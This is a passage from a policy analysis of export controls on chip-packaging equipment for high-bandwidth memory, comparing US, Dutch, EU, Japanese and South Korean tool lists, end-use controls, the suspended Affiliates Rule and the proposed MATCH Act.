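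The best reason to doubt that the gap matters much is that CXMT's yields are so poor even though no US country-wide rule prevents it from buying foreign bonders. If good machines were all it lacked, it could have bought them. SK hynix and its suppliers spent years learning how temperature, pressure, materials and die warpage interact, and CXMT would not get that knowledge by buying a bonder. Foreign suppliers may have held back their best machines, as the unconfirmed 2025 report about Hanmi suggests, or CXMT's yields might be even worse with Chinese bonders. But there is little evidence so far that access to bonders is enough to make HBM well.

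A new restriction might also come too late. In an earlier example, CXMT used 10,000 wafers a month for HBM, each with 400 good dies, which gave it 4 million dies a month to stack. If a bonder placed 400 dies an hour and ran for 600 hours a month, CXMT would need about 17 bonders. The speed is an assumption, but even at half that rate it would need only about 34. A company could buy that many before a rule took effect, although it would still need spare parts and would find it harder to expand later.

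A US listing would also do little by itself, because most leading suppliers are foreign. BIS could use a foreign direct product rule, as it did with the etchers, but its current exemptions would leave Japanese and Dutch bonders outside US control. The effect would depend on whether Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar rules.

The controls omit grinders as well as bonders, and both omissions are serious. CXMT must thin dies before stacking them, and Japanese companies, above all DISCO, lead the market for grinders. A ban on advanced grinders might therefore do as much damage as a ban on bonders. But factories use grinders, unlike bonders, for almost every kind of chip. A licence requirement for all grinders would affect a great deal of ordinary production, so an export rule would need a way to separate the machines for very thin HBM wafers from the rest.

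Thermocompression bonders have fewer ordinary uses, but those for HBM are still hard to separate from those for other advanced chips. Kulicke & Soffa (2026), a toolmaker based in Singapore, announced that it was offering memory makers a bonding platform that customers already used for advanced logic chips. This weakens the case for a control limited to HBM bonders. The overlap is less of a problem for a government that wants to slow China's progress in AI chips generally, since that government would probably want to restrict both uses.

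Bonders are probably the most important machines missing from the country-wide list, because CXMT struggles with the step they perform and China has few good substitutes for them. The case is stronger for thermocompression bonders than for hybrid bonders, even though hybrid bonding is more advanced. The body that sets the HBM standard is considering raising the height limit from about 775 to 900 micrometres, according to ZDNet Korea. Manufacturers could then keep using solder bumps in taller stacks, which might delay mass production with hybrid bonding by around five years.

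Hanmi aims to have its hybrid bonder ready for mass production in 2029 or 2030. In October 2026 it showed a thermocompression bonder for making HBM4 and planned to launch another, for wider memory dies, in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). A rule that listed only hybrid bonders would leave Chinese companies free to buy thermocompression bonders, which will probably stack most HBM for the rest of the decade.

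## How far do Dutch, Japanese and Korean controls reach?

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each have their own list of chipmaking machines that need an export licence. None of these lists appears to include bonders, grinders, dicing saws or moulding presses. Besi, DISCO and Hanmi can therefore normally sell these machines to an ordinary Chinese packaging plant without a licence from their own governments.

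### The Dutch equipment measures

The European Union has a common list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A member state can require licences for other items on grounds of public security. The Netherlands has done this for chipmaking machines since 2023 and has changed its national list three times.

| In force from | Main change to the Dutch list |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | The most advanced lithography scanners; protective films for extreme ultraviolet masks and the machines that make them; some tools for depositing thin layers and growing silicon crystals |
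| 7 September 2024 | Slightly less accurate scanners |
| 1 April 2025 | Cleaning tools, more deposition tools, inspection and alignment-measuring tools, and software for optimising lithography masks |
| 15 November 2025 | No new machines, but several entries moved to the EU list |

The Dutch government published the first version of its controls on advanced chipmaking machines, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), on 30 June 2023. It argued that the machines could help make chips for advanced weapons, so it needed to check the buyer and the intended use before each sale. The rule does not mention China and applies to every destination outside the EU. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) called it "country-neutral". Officials consider each application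 separately, so they can approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same one to a Chinese buyer.

Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024) extended the Dutch controls to scanners with less accurate overlay, which is how closely a scanner aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The original limit was an error of 1.50 nanometres or less, and the new entry covers errors up to 2.40. The government expected nine extra licence applications at first and five a year after that, compared with 24 and then 20 a year under the 2023 rule. The numbers are small because very few Dutch companies make the listed machines.

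No version has an entry for etching vias or for thinning, cutting, joining or moulding dies. As on the US list, the scanner entries and several deposition entries concern features far finer than interposer wiring or vias.

The Dutch entry closest to packaging covers cleaning tools. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025) added machines with several chambers or stations that remove oxides or contamination from surfaces by a dry process. The entry has no limit on feature size. Hybrid bonding needs extremely clean surfaces, so a separate cleaning machine on a bonding line might need a licence, although the bonder itself would not.

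The same rule did more to restrict DRAM production. The Dutch government signed it six weeks after the December 2024 US rule, with almost the same thresholds for tools that coat DRAM capacitors. The Dutch version is stricter on paper because it requires a licence for any buyer outside the EU from an aspect ratio of 50:1, whereas the United States requires one for every Chinese buyer only above 200:1.

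### Besi and the EU list

The Dutch company Besi is the best-known maker of hybrid bonders, so the Dutch list matters more for these machines than for any other packaging tool. The latest version of the list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), has no entry for hybrid bonders. It also has none for flip-chip bonders or other die-attach machines, which place dies on a substrate or on other dies.

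The Dutch government shortened its list that month because the European Commission had added several of the same items to the EU list, including the most accurate deep ultraviolet scanners and the films for extreme ultraviolet masks. The EU list binds every member state, whereas the Dutch list does not apply to EV Group in Austria, SUSS MicroTec in Germany or SET in France. An EU entry for temporary or hybrid bonders would therefore cover several important makers.

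The EU does not appear to have added a control on hybrid bonders. The Dutch government said the change mostly concerned items that the Netherlands already controlled. Only two items were new to Dutch exporters, and the government knew of no company in the country that made or exported either. Besi makes and exports hybrid bonders, so neither item can be a hybrid bonder. The Dutch government could have listed bonders separately during 2026, but a new licence requirement for one of the country's largest chip companies would probably have attracted a lot of attention.

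Adding bonders to the Dutch control list would also be awkward. The Dutch rules are country-neutral, so Besi would need permission to supply TSMC in Taiwan or SK hynix in South Korea, unless the government issued a general licence for trusted destinations. The rules also require a licence only for exports "from the Netherlands", and Besi assembles many of its machines in Malaysia, so an entry for the machine alone would not cover a bonder shipped from there to China. The existing Dutch entries for machines have companion entries for the technology needed to make them. A similar entry for bonders would at least let the government attach conditions when Besi sent designs to its Malaysian factory.

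### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft list on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2023). It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. The rules apply to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) points out, although many reports described them as a measure against China. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

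Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023) sorts the 23 new items by manufacturing step:

| Step | Number of items | Closest packaging tool |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools that line and fill vias |
| Lithography | 4 | Steppers for interposer wiring |
| Cleaning | 3 | Cleaning tools used before bonding |
| Etching | 3 | Via etchers |
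| Annealing | 1 | Ovens that melt solder bumps |
| Inspection | 1 | Inspection tools for bumps and bonded dies |

Japan's 2023 rules have no category for grinding, dicing, bonding or moulding, so they leave out the grinders and saws of DISCO and Accretech, TOWA's moulding presses, and the bonders of Shinkawa, Toray Engineering and Shibaura. These are among the machines for which China depends most on Japan.

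The three etching items are harder to judge, because they could apply to via etchers even when customers use them for packaging. They probably do not cover most via etchers. DIGITIMES, citing Japanese press reports, said the 23 items were mostly for chips at 10 to 14 nanometres and below. Even the United States had no entry for via etchers until December 2024. A Japanese via etcher could still happen to meet one of the thresholds, as some American ones probably did under the 2023 US list.

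According to the press reports, the rules were expected to affect about ten Japanese suppliers, including Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric and Ulvac. Tokyo Electron also makes temporary bonders, so it might need a licence to send a deposition tool to a Chinese factory but not to send a temporary bonder there.

Japan has changed its list at least twice since then. On 28 May 2025, METI added a group of "important and emerging" technologies (METI, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）*, 2025). That change does not seem to have included bonders, because Zakaria still found no restrictions on HBM bonding equipment six months later. It is less certain that the change excluded all other packaging tools.

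METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) covers the amendments that took effect by 14 February 2026. The electronics amendments concern processors, chips that work at very low temperatures, modules with programmable chips, oscilloscopes and certain substrates, but add no chipmaking or packaging machines.

### South Korea's list and Hanmi's bonders

South Korea was slower to control chipmaking equipment. On 13 July 2026 its trade ministry proposed a new version of its strategic-items list, to take effect on 1 September. According to *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, the ministry planned to add machines for growing silicon and silicon-germanium layers, more lithography equipment, films for extreme ultraviolet masks, and eight kinds of deposition tool. Japan and the Netherlands had controlled similar machines since 2023.

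The summary lists no bonders, grinders or other packaging machines. Hanmi and Hanwha Semitech therefore seem free under Korean law to sell thermocompression bonders to most Chinese buyers, unless the government uses its catch-all powers.

Hanmi's behaviour supports this reading. It supplied thermocompression bonders to Chinese customers in 2024, according to a Korean press report cited by TrendForce (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) reports that Hanmi showed its new bonders in March 2026 at a Shanghai trade fair it officially sponsored. Hanmi could still have needed licences, since a government can require them and grant them. But if it stopped shipments in 2025, as rumours claimed, it was probably making a commercial or political choice rather than obeying a Korean ban.

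South Korea restricts know-how more tightly than machines. A 2006 law requires companies to get approval for exports of "national core technologies", or at least report them. A newer law protects "national high-tech strategic technologies". The official lists have included methods for making, stacking and testing advanced DRAM. SK hynix could not freely sell CXMT its process for bonding HBM, and an engineer who took that process to China could face prosecution.

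These technology-transfer rules may slow CXMT more than export controls on bonders would, because CXMT can buy machines but still struggles to stack dies reliably. However, it is hard to tell when ordinary customer support becomes an export of protected technology. A toolmaker that has spent years adjusting its bonders for SK hynix learns a lot about the process, and its engineers may use some of that knowledge when they install a similar machine in China.

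### Does Korean law control HBM?

Samsung and SK hynix need a US licence to send HBM to China, but they do not seem to need a Korean one. After the December 2024 US rule, DIGITIMES reported that Samsung had been selling some lower-specification HBM to China and that these sales were a small part of its HBM revenue. South Korea did not introduce its own HBM control in response.

Korea's 2026 proposal would tighten controls on processors but not on memory. The existing Korean entry covers chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 and can exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The ministry proposed to drop the bandwidth condition. Japan did the same in February 2026; its old test did not count traffic between the processor and DRAM. Neither version of the Korean entry would apply to a separate HBM stack, which has no processor to measure.

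The new Korean entry would also not cover the packages that smugglers reportedly use to move HBM out of South Korea, because the processors in them could have a TPP far below 6,000. Even Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of only about 2,300. Korean customs officers can act against a false declaration, but they may have no grounds under Korean law to stop a package that the exporter describes accurately.

If Washington relaxed its HBM controls, as China has requested, Korean law would apparently not stop Samsung and SK hynix from selling HBM to Huawei again. The controls on most of the world's HBM therefore depend on a US rule that Washington can change without South Korea's consent.

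### Which countries did the United States exempt?

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued foreign direct product rules that, without exemptions, would have let the US government restrict a large share of Dutch and Japanese equipment sales to China. BIS avoided much of the potential conflict by exempting 33 countries, listed in supplement no. 4 to part 742 of its regulations.

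Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and most of Europe are exempt. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not, although all of them produce equipment or parts for the chip industry. Because the exemption depends on where a machine ships from, a Besi machine could be exempt if it shipped from the Netherlands but not from Malaysia.

BIS exempted countries that had equivalent controls of their own. If the Dutch government already decides whether ASML may send a scanner to China, a second decision by the US government adds little and causes resentment. Japan and the Netherlands qualified through their 2023 control lists. South Korea had no comparable list at the time.

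But the "equivalent" controls cannot have been identical to the US ones, because the December rule put via etchers on the US list and the Dutch list still had no entry for them a year later. Japan's list probably does not cover most of them either. Under the exemption, a Japanese company could sell a via etcher with few American parts to an ordinary Chinese packaging plant without a US licence, and it might not need a Japanese one. The same machine from South Korea would need a US licence. The exemption therefore opened a gap in one of the few US packaging controls.

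South Korea's absence from the list caused less trouble than might be expected. At a meeting on 6 December 2024, toolmakers told the trade ministry that the final rule had removed some uncertainty and partly reflected their views, according to Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role"*. Asia Business Daily also reported that the government had expected the equipment rules to have little effect on Korean firms. Parts of the US rule do not apply where South Korea has an equivalent control, so it could take back some decisions from Washington by adding deposition tools to its own control list. South Korea does not seem to have gained the full exemption by December 2026.

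This arrangement gives allies a reason to copy entries from the US list, but not to go beyond it. The United States has no country-wide control on bonders, so South Korea would gain nothing from Washington by listing Hanmi's machines and would lose sales to competitors in Singapore. Japan and the Netherlands have even less reason to list packaging tools, because they are exempt either way.

### Why is there no common list?

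The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members have coordinated controls on weapons and dual-use goods since 1996, was the obvious place to write a common list. Many control lists, including those of the EU, Japan and South Korea, take most of their dual-use entries from it. But its 42 members decide by consensus, and one of them is Russia. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other members have had little prospect of agreeing with it on sensitive new technologies. China is not a member, but any member that wants to protect its trade with China can also block a proposal.

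Japan adapted its policy for cases where political motives prevent consensus on export controls. In April 2024, a government advisory panel recommended that Japan respond to such cases by starting controls with its allies and other like-minded countries, under certain conditions. CISTEC's *２０２５年度定例のリスト改正等について* (2025), a commentary from a Japanese export-control association, quotes this advice and identifies which of Japan's latest changes came from the Wassenaar Arrangement.

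Wassenaar members can still agree on technical matters. For instance, they relaxed the control on fast oscilloscopes by raising the threshold from 60 to 90 gigahertz. But Japan agreed on its new processor threshold only with allies and like-minded countries, and its control on modules with programmable chips also came from outside Wassenaar.

The same kind of cooperation seems to have shaped the lists of chipmaking machines. The EU moved one Dutch entry, for plasma tools that fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with an insulator, to number 3B501.n.5 on its own list. South Korea's 2026 proposal uses the same number for the same kind of machine. The EU and South Korea are unlikely to have chosen that number independently, so they probably worked from a shared text.

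A group of willing countries can therefore write common entries without Russia. The Wassenaar deadlock explains why controls on chipmaking equipment spread from country to country instead of appearing everywhere at once, but it is a poor explanation for the missing packaging tools. The allies were free to include bonders in the entries they negotiated among themselves, but do not seem to have done so. They mostly followed the United States in choosing which machines to control, and so shared its focus on the front end.

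A Wassenaar listing would also have solved only part of the problem, because members agree on what to control but each government decides which licences to grant. Even if all 42 members had listed hybrid bonders, the Netherlands could still have approved every sale to China.

The table compares the lists for five tools important for HBM. The US column shows whether every buyer in China needs a licence, and the other columns show whether each list has an entry for the tool. "Apparently not" means that the available descriptions of a list do not mention such a tool.

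| Tool | United States | Netherlands | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via etcher | Yes, if fast and precise | No | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
| Temporary bonder | No | No | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Grinder | No | No | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Thermocompression bonder | No | No | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
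| Hybrid bonder | No | No | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |

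## Can end-use controls replace a list of tools?

Most Chinese companies can buy a thermocompression bonder without a US licence. In other cases, the seller may need one because of what the buyer's plant makes, because the buyer is on the Entity List, or because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written to the seller about a particular customer. These controls can be quick and precise, but they work only when someone knows enough about the buyer. For most foreign-made machines, they also depend on a list of tools.

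### What the plant makes

The end-use control in section 744.23 of the EAR applies to Chinese plants that make advanced-node integrated circuits. If the exporter knows that a plant makes such chips, the control covers any item under US jurisdiction. If the exporter doesn't know, it needs a licence only for chip-industry equipment, materials, software and technology that have their own entries on the US list. That includes a bonder in entry 3B991 but not an EAR99 moulding press, so even a low-level entry like 3B991 can matter to a seller who knows little about its customer.

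The back-end exclusion exempts most bonders from both requirements, so an American company can normally equip a Chinese packaging line. Where the exclusion does not apply, officials presume denial for plants owned by Chinese companies and approval for many owned by American and allied companies, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

The exclusion is hardest to apply to through-silicon vias. Since January 2025, a DRAM die has counted as advanced if it has more than 3,000 of them. Suppose a packaging company buys wafers of older DRAM and adds 4,000 vias to each die. The dies then count as advanced, so the work presumably alters their technology level, and an American company would need a licence to supply a plating tool for it. CXMT's dies are already advanced, so its suppliers could argue that adding vias does not alter their technology level. The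 rule would then be stricter for the less capable company, which would be odd. BIS could avoid this by treating via-making as front-end work, but it does not seem to have said publicly whether it does.

### Who the buyer is

Most leading bonders are foreign, and section 744.23 does not apply to foreign machines outside US jurisdiction. The Footnote 5 rule brings some of these machines under US jurisdiction when they are going to certain organisations on the Entity List.

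The seller has to check the buyer, the type of machine and the machine's connection with American technology. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* sets out the first two tests. For the rule to apply, a Footnote 5 organisation must be a party to the sale, such as the purchaser or end user, or the seller must know that the machine will become part of something the organisation makes or buys. The machine must also fit one of the entries the rule names, such as 3B991.

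The test for American technology is the easiest to meet, because BIS presumes that any machine containing a chip meets it. Even a cheap Taiwanese chip controlling the motors of a bonder designed in Singapore would trigger the presumption. The seller could try to show that no American technology went into making the chip, but would struggle to do this for every chip in a complicated machine.

### One bonder, three buyers

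Suppose ASMPT wants to ship a thermocompression bonder from Singapore. The machine has few American parts, and ASMPT has classified it under 3B991.

The first buyer is XMC, the Footnote 5 memory company in Wuhan. ASMPT needs a US licence and would probably not get one.

The second is Tongfu Microelectronics, one of China's largest packaging companies. It was on no US export control list in April 2026, according to *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026). The Footnote 5 rule does not apply to Tongfu, and the bonder has too few American parts to fall under US jurisdiction, so ASMPT can ship it to Tongfu without a US licence. An American seller could probably do the same because of the back-end exclusion.

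The third buyer is a new company, 60% owned by XMC. BIS has traditionally treated an Entity List entry as covering the named organisation but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. ASMPT therefore needs no licence if the subsidiary is a genuine customer, but it does if XMC is the purchaser or if ASMPT knows that the subsidiary will pass the machine to XMC.

Tongfu might also be able to use its bonder to stack dies for XMC. As Mondaq describes it, the Footnote 5 test depends on who takes part in the sale of the machine and whether the machine becomes part of another product. A bonder does not become part of the stacks it makes, so if XMC had no role in buying it, ordinary packaging work for XMC might not meet the test, although BIS could argue that XMC was an end user. This matters because chip companies routinely pay others to do their packaging.

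### The suspended rule on affiliates

BIS tried to address the subsidiary problem in September 2025. Under its Affiliates Rule, the restrictions on a listed company also apply to any foreign company it owns at least 50% of. The ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed owners are added together (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). If XMC owned 30% of a foreign packaging company and another listed firm owned 25%, the restrictions would apply because the combined stake would be 55%.

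The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, so at the start of December 2026 ASMPT could still sell to XMC's subsidiary without a US licence. Unless BIS acts again, the same sale will need a licence after 10 January.

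The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, in return for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The law firm also tells exporters that they must still investigate when they learn that a customer has a listed owner. That duty is legally doubtful, because BIS suspended the rule's changes to the part of the regulations that contains such warnings. Investigating is still sensible, since a listed owner may be the real buyer.

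### The letters about Hua Hong

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to individual companies. In April 2026 the Commerce Department told several suppliers to stop certain shipments to two plants belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who believed Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the suppliers contacted.

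One of the plants, Fab 6 in Shanghai, belongs to Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali Microelectronics. Huali's website listed Fab 6 as having 28/22-nanometre technology. But Reuters had reported in March that Huali was developing a 7-nanometre process there, with help from a toolmaker backed by Huawei, and hoped to process a few thousand wafers a month with it by the end of the year. The other plant, 8a, did not appear on the website. Reuters' sources believed it was under construction.

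An exporter that checked only the website would have had little reason to think that section 744.23 applied to Fab 6. A letter lets the government act on intelligence that suppliers don't have, and a supplier that receives one can no longer claim ignorance. Officials also don't have to write a public rule, which can take months.

The sources said the letters covered tools and other materials, but Reuters did not mention packaging equipment. BIS could send similar letters about bonders or grinders. A letter to Applied Materials about via-plating tools for a Chinese memory plant would probably stop most direct sales. A letter to Hanmi would do much less, because BIS can require a licence only for items under US jurisdiction, and Hanmi's bonders are often outside it.

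Similar limits apply to the Hua Hong letters. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called them a welcome first step but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also buy substitutes from foreign or Chinese companies. Letters restrict only the companies that receive them, so their competitors can go on selling. BIS has sometimes solved this by turning letters into general rules, as it did after writing to Nvidia, AMD and the three big American toolmakers in 2022. Under the Trump administration, it has used letters fairly often but has not always followed them with regulations.

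### Vetting the packaging companies

For advanced logic chips, BIS has gone further by creating a list of packaging companies that it trusts. This system controls the chips that leave a packaging plant but doesn't cover the plant's purchases of machines.

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, might receive an order for a die with 20 billion transistors and not know that a packaging company will later join two of these dies and add HBM to make an AI accelerator. Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. In January 2025, BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that customers could hide a chip's purpose by having another company package it.

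BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip, and so needs a licence for every destination in the world, if it is made at 16/14 nanometres or below or has three-dimensional transistors, as the law firm WSGR explains. The January 2025 rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The chip's designer has approval from BIS or qualifies as "authorised".
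2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the package is below a transistor limit.
3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

In the January 2025 text, the transistor limit depends on whether the package contains HBM. A package with HBM must have fewer than 30 billion transistors, while the limit for a package without it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A package with 33 billion transistors shipped in 2027 could overcome the presumption if it used ordinary memory, but not if it contained HBM. BIS is using the memory as evidence of what the chip is for, which is sensible because few chips outside AI and supercomputing need such expensive memory.

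Checking is also fairly easy. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density. An OSAT can see how many dies go into the package and whether HBM is among them. BIS preferred these facts to customers' claims about performance, since a foundry often can't tell how fast a finished product will be, even from the design files.

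No Chinese chip packager had approval when Wilcox wrote, and a company with a Chinese parent cannot get it, wherever its plants are. Since 13 April 2025, an advanced chip that passes through an unapproved packager has needed a licence unless the chip's designer is approved, so a well-known American designer can still have its chips packaged in China. Wilcox overlooks this exception and says that every such chip needs a licence.

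### The November 2026 changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been fairly lenient with chip designers. In April 2026, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave them until the end of the year to apply for approval, and let applicants count as authorised for 180 days after that. Foundries that rely on a designer's authorised status must also send BIS quarterly reports, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

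The rule of 19 November 2026 is stricter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and OSATs now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, and that the options depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed the change at designers in places where AI chips require a licence, because it wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries that have their chips made elsewhere. For some of these designers, a transistor count by an approved OSAT is apparently no longer enough to overcome the presumption.

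The change also affects companies outside China. Designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those without existing approval. Packaging companies may have to turn away ordinary customers or wait for licences.

The system makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have an advanced chip made by TSMC and quietly packaged with HBM in a third country. It does much less to restrict chips made and packaged in China. A packaging company there that lacks US approval can still buy a Japanese grinder and a Korean bonder. Tighter control of packaging outside China may even bring it more customers.

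### Catch-all powers in Europe, Japan and South Korea

The main bonder and grinder suppliers are outside the United States, so end-use controls would be a good substitute for a tool list only if other countries had similar powers. All the main suppliers' governments have catch-all controls, but these are hard to apply to AI chips.

Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for illegally exported military equipment. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. A hybrid bonder for a commercial AI chip does not obviously fit any of these categories. Even the military category is uncertain for China, because the EU's embargo rests on a 1989 political declaration and lawyers can dispute whether it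 counts.

Article 10 of the regulation is more promising. It lets a member state require a licence for an item that another member state has put on its national list. If the Netherlands listed temporary bonders, for example, Austria could tell EV Group that it needed a licence to export them, without writing a list of its own. But this power depends on another member state listing the tool first, and the Dutch list has no entry for temporary bonders.

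Japan's catch-all control covers almost all industrial goods. It applies when an exporter learns of certain weapons-related uses, or when METI tells the exporter that it needs a licence. Japan tightened the part on conventional weapons in October 2025. METI could probably stop a DISCO grinder bound for a plant with a clear military customer, but would have more trouble stopping one bound for a company that makes memory for commercial data centres.

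South Korea calls its version of the catch-all control a "situational licence". It too began as a control on weapons programmes, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government used it to require licences for more than a thousand kinds of goods going to Russia and Belarus. A government can therefore turn a catch-all control into a country-wide list when it has a strong enough political reason. South Korea has done nothing comparable for chip packaging in China.

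There is no publicly known case of the EU, Japan or South Korea using a catch-all power to stop a packaging tool from going to China. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because governments rarely publish such decisions and companies have little reason to mention a lost sale. But Hanmi openly marketed new bonders in Shanghai in March 2026, so South Korea, at least, was not strongly discouraging those sales.

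### What these controls miss

The most serious weakness of end-use controls is that they depend on what the seller knows. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a seller "knows" a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and it can't escape liability by deliberately ignoring the signs. But an honest seller can still be wrong, as Fab 6 shows. Exporters had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to name the plants that make advanced chips, and partly for this reason the bureau added many companies to the Entity List in December 2024.

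Naming companies is difficult when the industry keeps growing. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) reports that advanced packaging in China has spread from the largest OSATs to specialist firms and startups, many of which are aiming at AI. BIS would have to find these companies, learn what they do and decide whether to list each one. A country-wide control on bonders would cover them all from the start, including those founded after BIS wrote it.

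End-use controls also leave little public record. The text of the Hua Hong letters is not public, and outsiders know about them only because people talked to Reuters. Licence applications are also generally confidential under US law. A researcher can see from entry 3B001 which via etchers need a licence, but cannot tell how many sellers have received letters about packaging tools or how many have turned down a suspicious order.

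Another problem is that Chinese companies already have some of the technology. In 2016, AMD sold an 85% stake in its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. China's main state chip fund provided around three-quarters of the money. AMD also gave the plants a free, permanent and irrevocable licence to use its packaging technology. Wilcox found the details in a Tongfu filing, which states that the plants may use the technology for other customers as well as AMD, and keep the licence even if AMD sells its remaining shares.

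Engineers who have used a process for ten years would still know it after a new rule took effect. BIS could put Tongfu on the Entity List, which would restrict new equipment and technical help, but this would also hurt AMD. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, and Wilcox argues that no other supplier could handle that much work for AMD's main processors.

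The case is less alarming for HBM than it might sound, because the licence covers older processes that advanced packaging builds on, and AMD had TSMC package its MI300X, an AI accelerator with HBM. Tongfu named Huawei's chip-design subsidiary as an important customer, but Wilcox found no filing that showed Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone except AMD. Adding bonders to a control list today would not take back the licensed technology either. A control on packaging technology might have helped in 2016, but few people in Washington then thought it was worth protecting.

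### Where end-use controls work better

End-use controls have advantages for machines with many ordinary uses. Grinders are the clearest case, because a control on sales to a few memory plants would not affect most other sales. BIS has said that it tries to limit advanced chip production without much harm to commercial supply chains, though it admits that such targeted rules are more complex.

End-use controls also adapt faster than a list. If BIS defined a controlled bonder by its accuracy, a toolmaker might sell a slightly less accurate model that was almost as useful. A control on the plant where the bonder is used would still apply to the new model, as well as to spare parts, bonding films and used machines. Officials can also tighten or relax such a control for one buyer without changing the rules for everyone.

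End-use controls suit HBM better than chip packaging in general. HBM requires large numbers of DRAM dies, which few Chinese companies can make, so the US government could monitor CXMT and a handful of others much more easily than every firm that packages chips. It could start by putting CXMT on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation and removing the back-end exclusion for plants that stack HBM.

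That would restrict American bonders and those ASMPT ships from Singapore, but Hanmi and Besi could still supply CXMT from South Korea and the Netherlands. To stop those sales, BIS would have to name bonders in 3B993 and persuade the Dutch government to control them too.

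## Why do toolmakers and allied governments object?

Toolmakers object to wider export controls mainly because they sell so much to China. Allied governments share that concern, and they also want to decide for themselves what their companies may export. Nearly all their public objections concern lithography scanners and chipmaking equipment in general. The clearest objections about packaging came from companies that wanted BIS to exempt back-end equipment from the October 2022 rule, and BIS largely agreed. There has been little argument over bonders and grinders since, probably because no government has openly proposed to list them.

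The sharpest dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would press allied countries to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment and extend US jurisdiction to their exports if they refused.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senators introduced a companion bill on 8 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

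Supporters of the MATCH Act think the allies have had enough time to act on their own. The biggest remaining difference between U.S. and allied controls is over servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese plants where Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not.

Under the bill, US officials would identify the most important tools and Chinese plants, then ask allied governments to restrict sales of those tools and sales to those plants. At the deadline, the officials would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so, or name the ones that had not. The United States would then impose its own controls on exports from the named countries.

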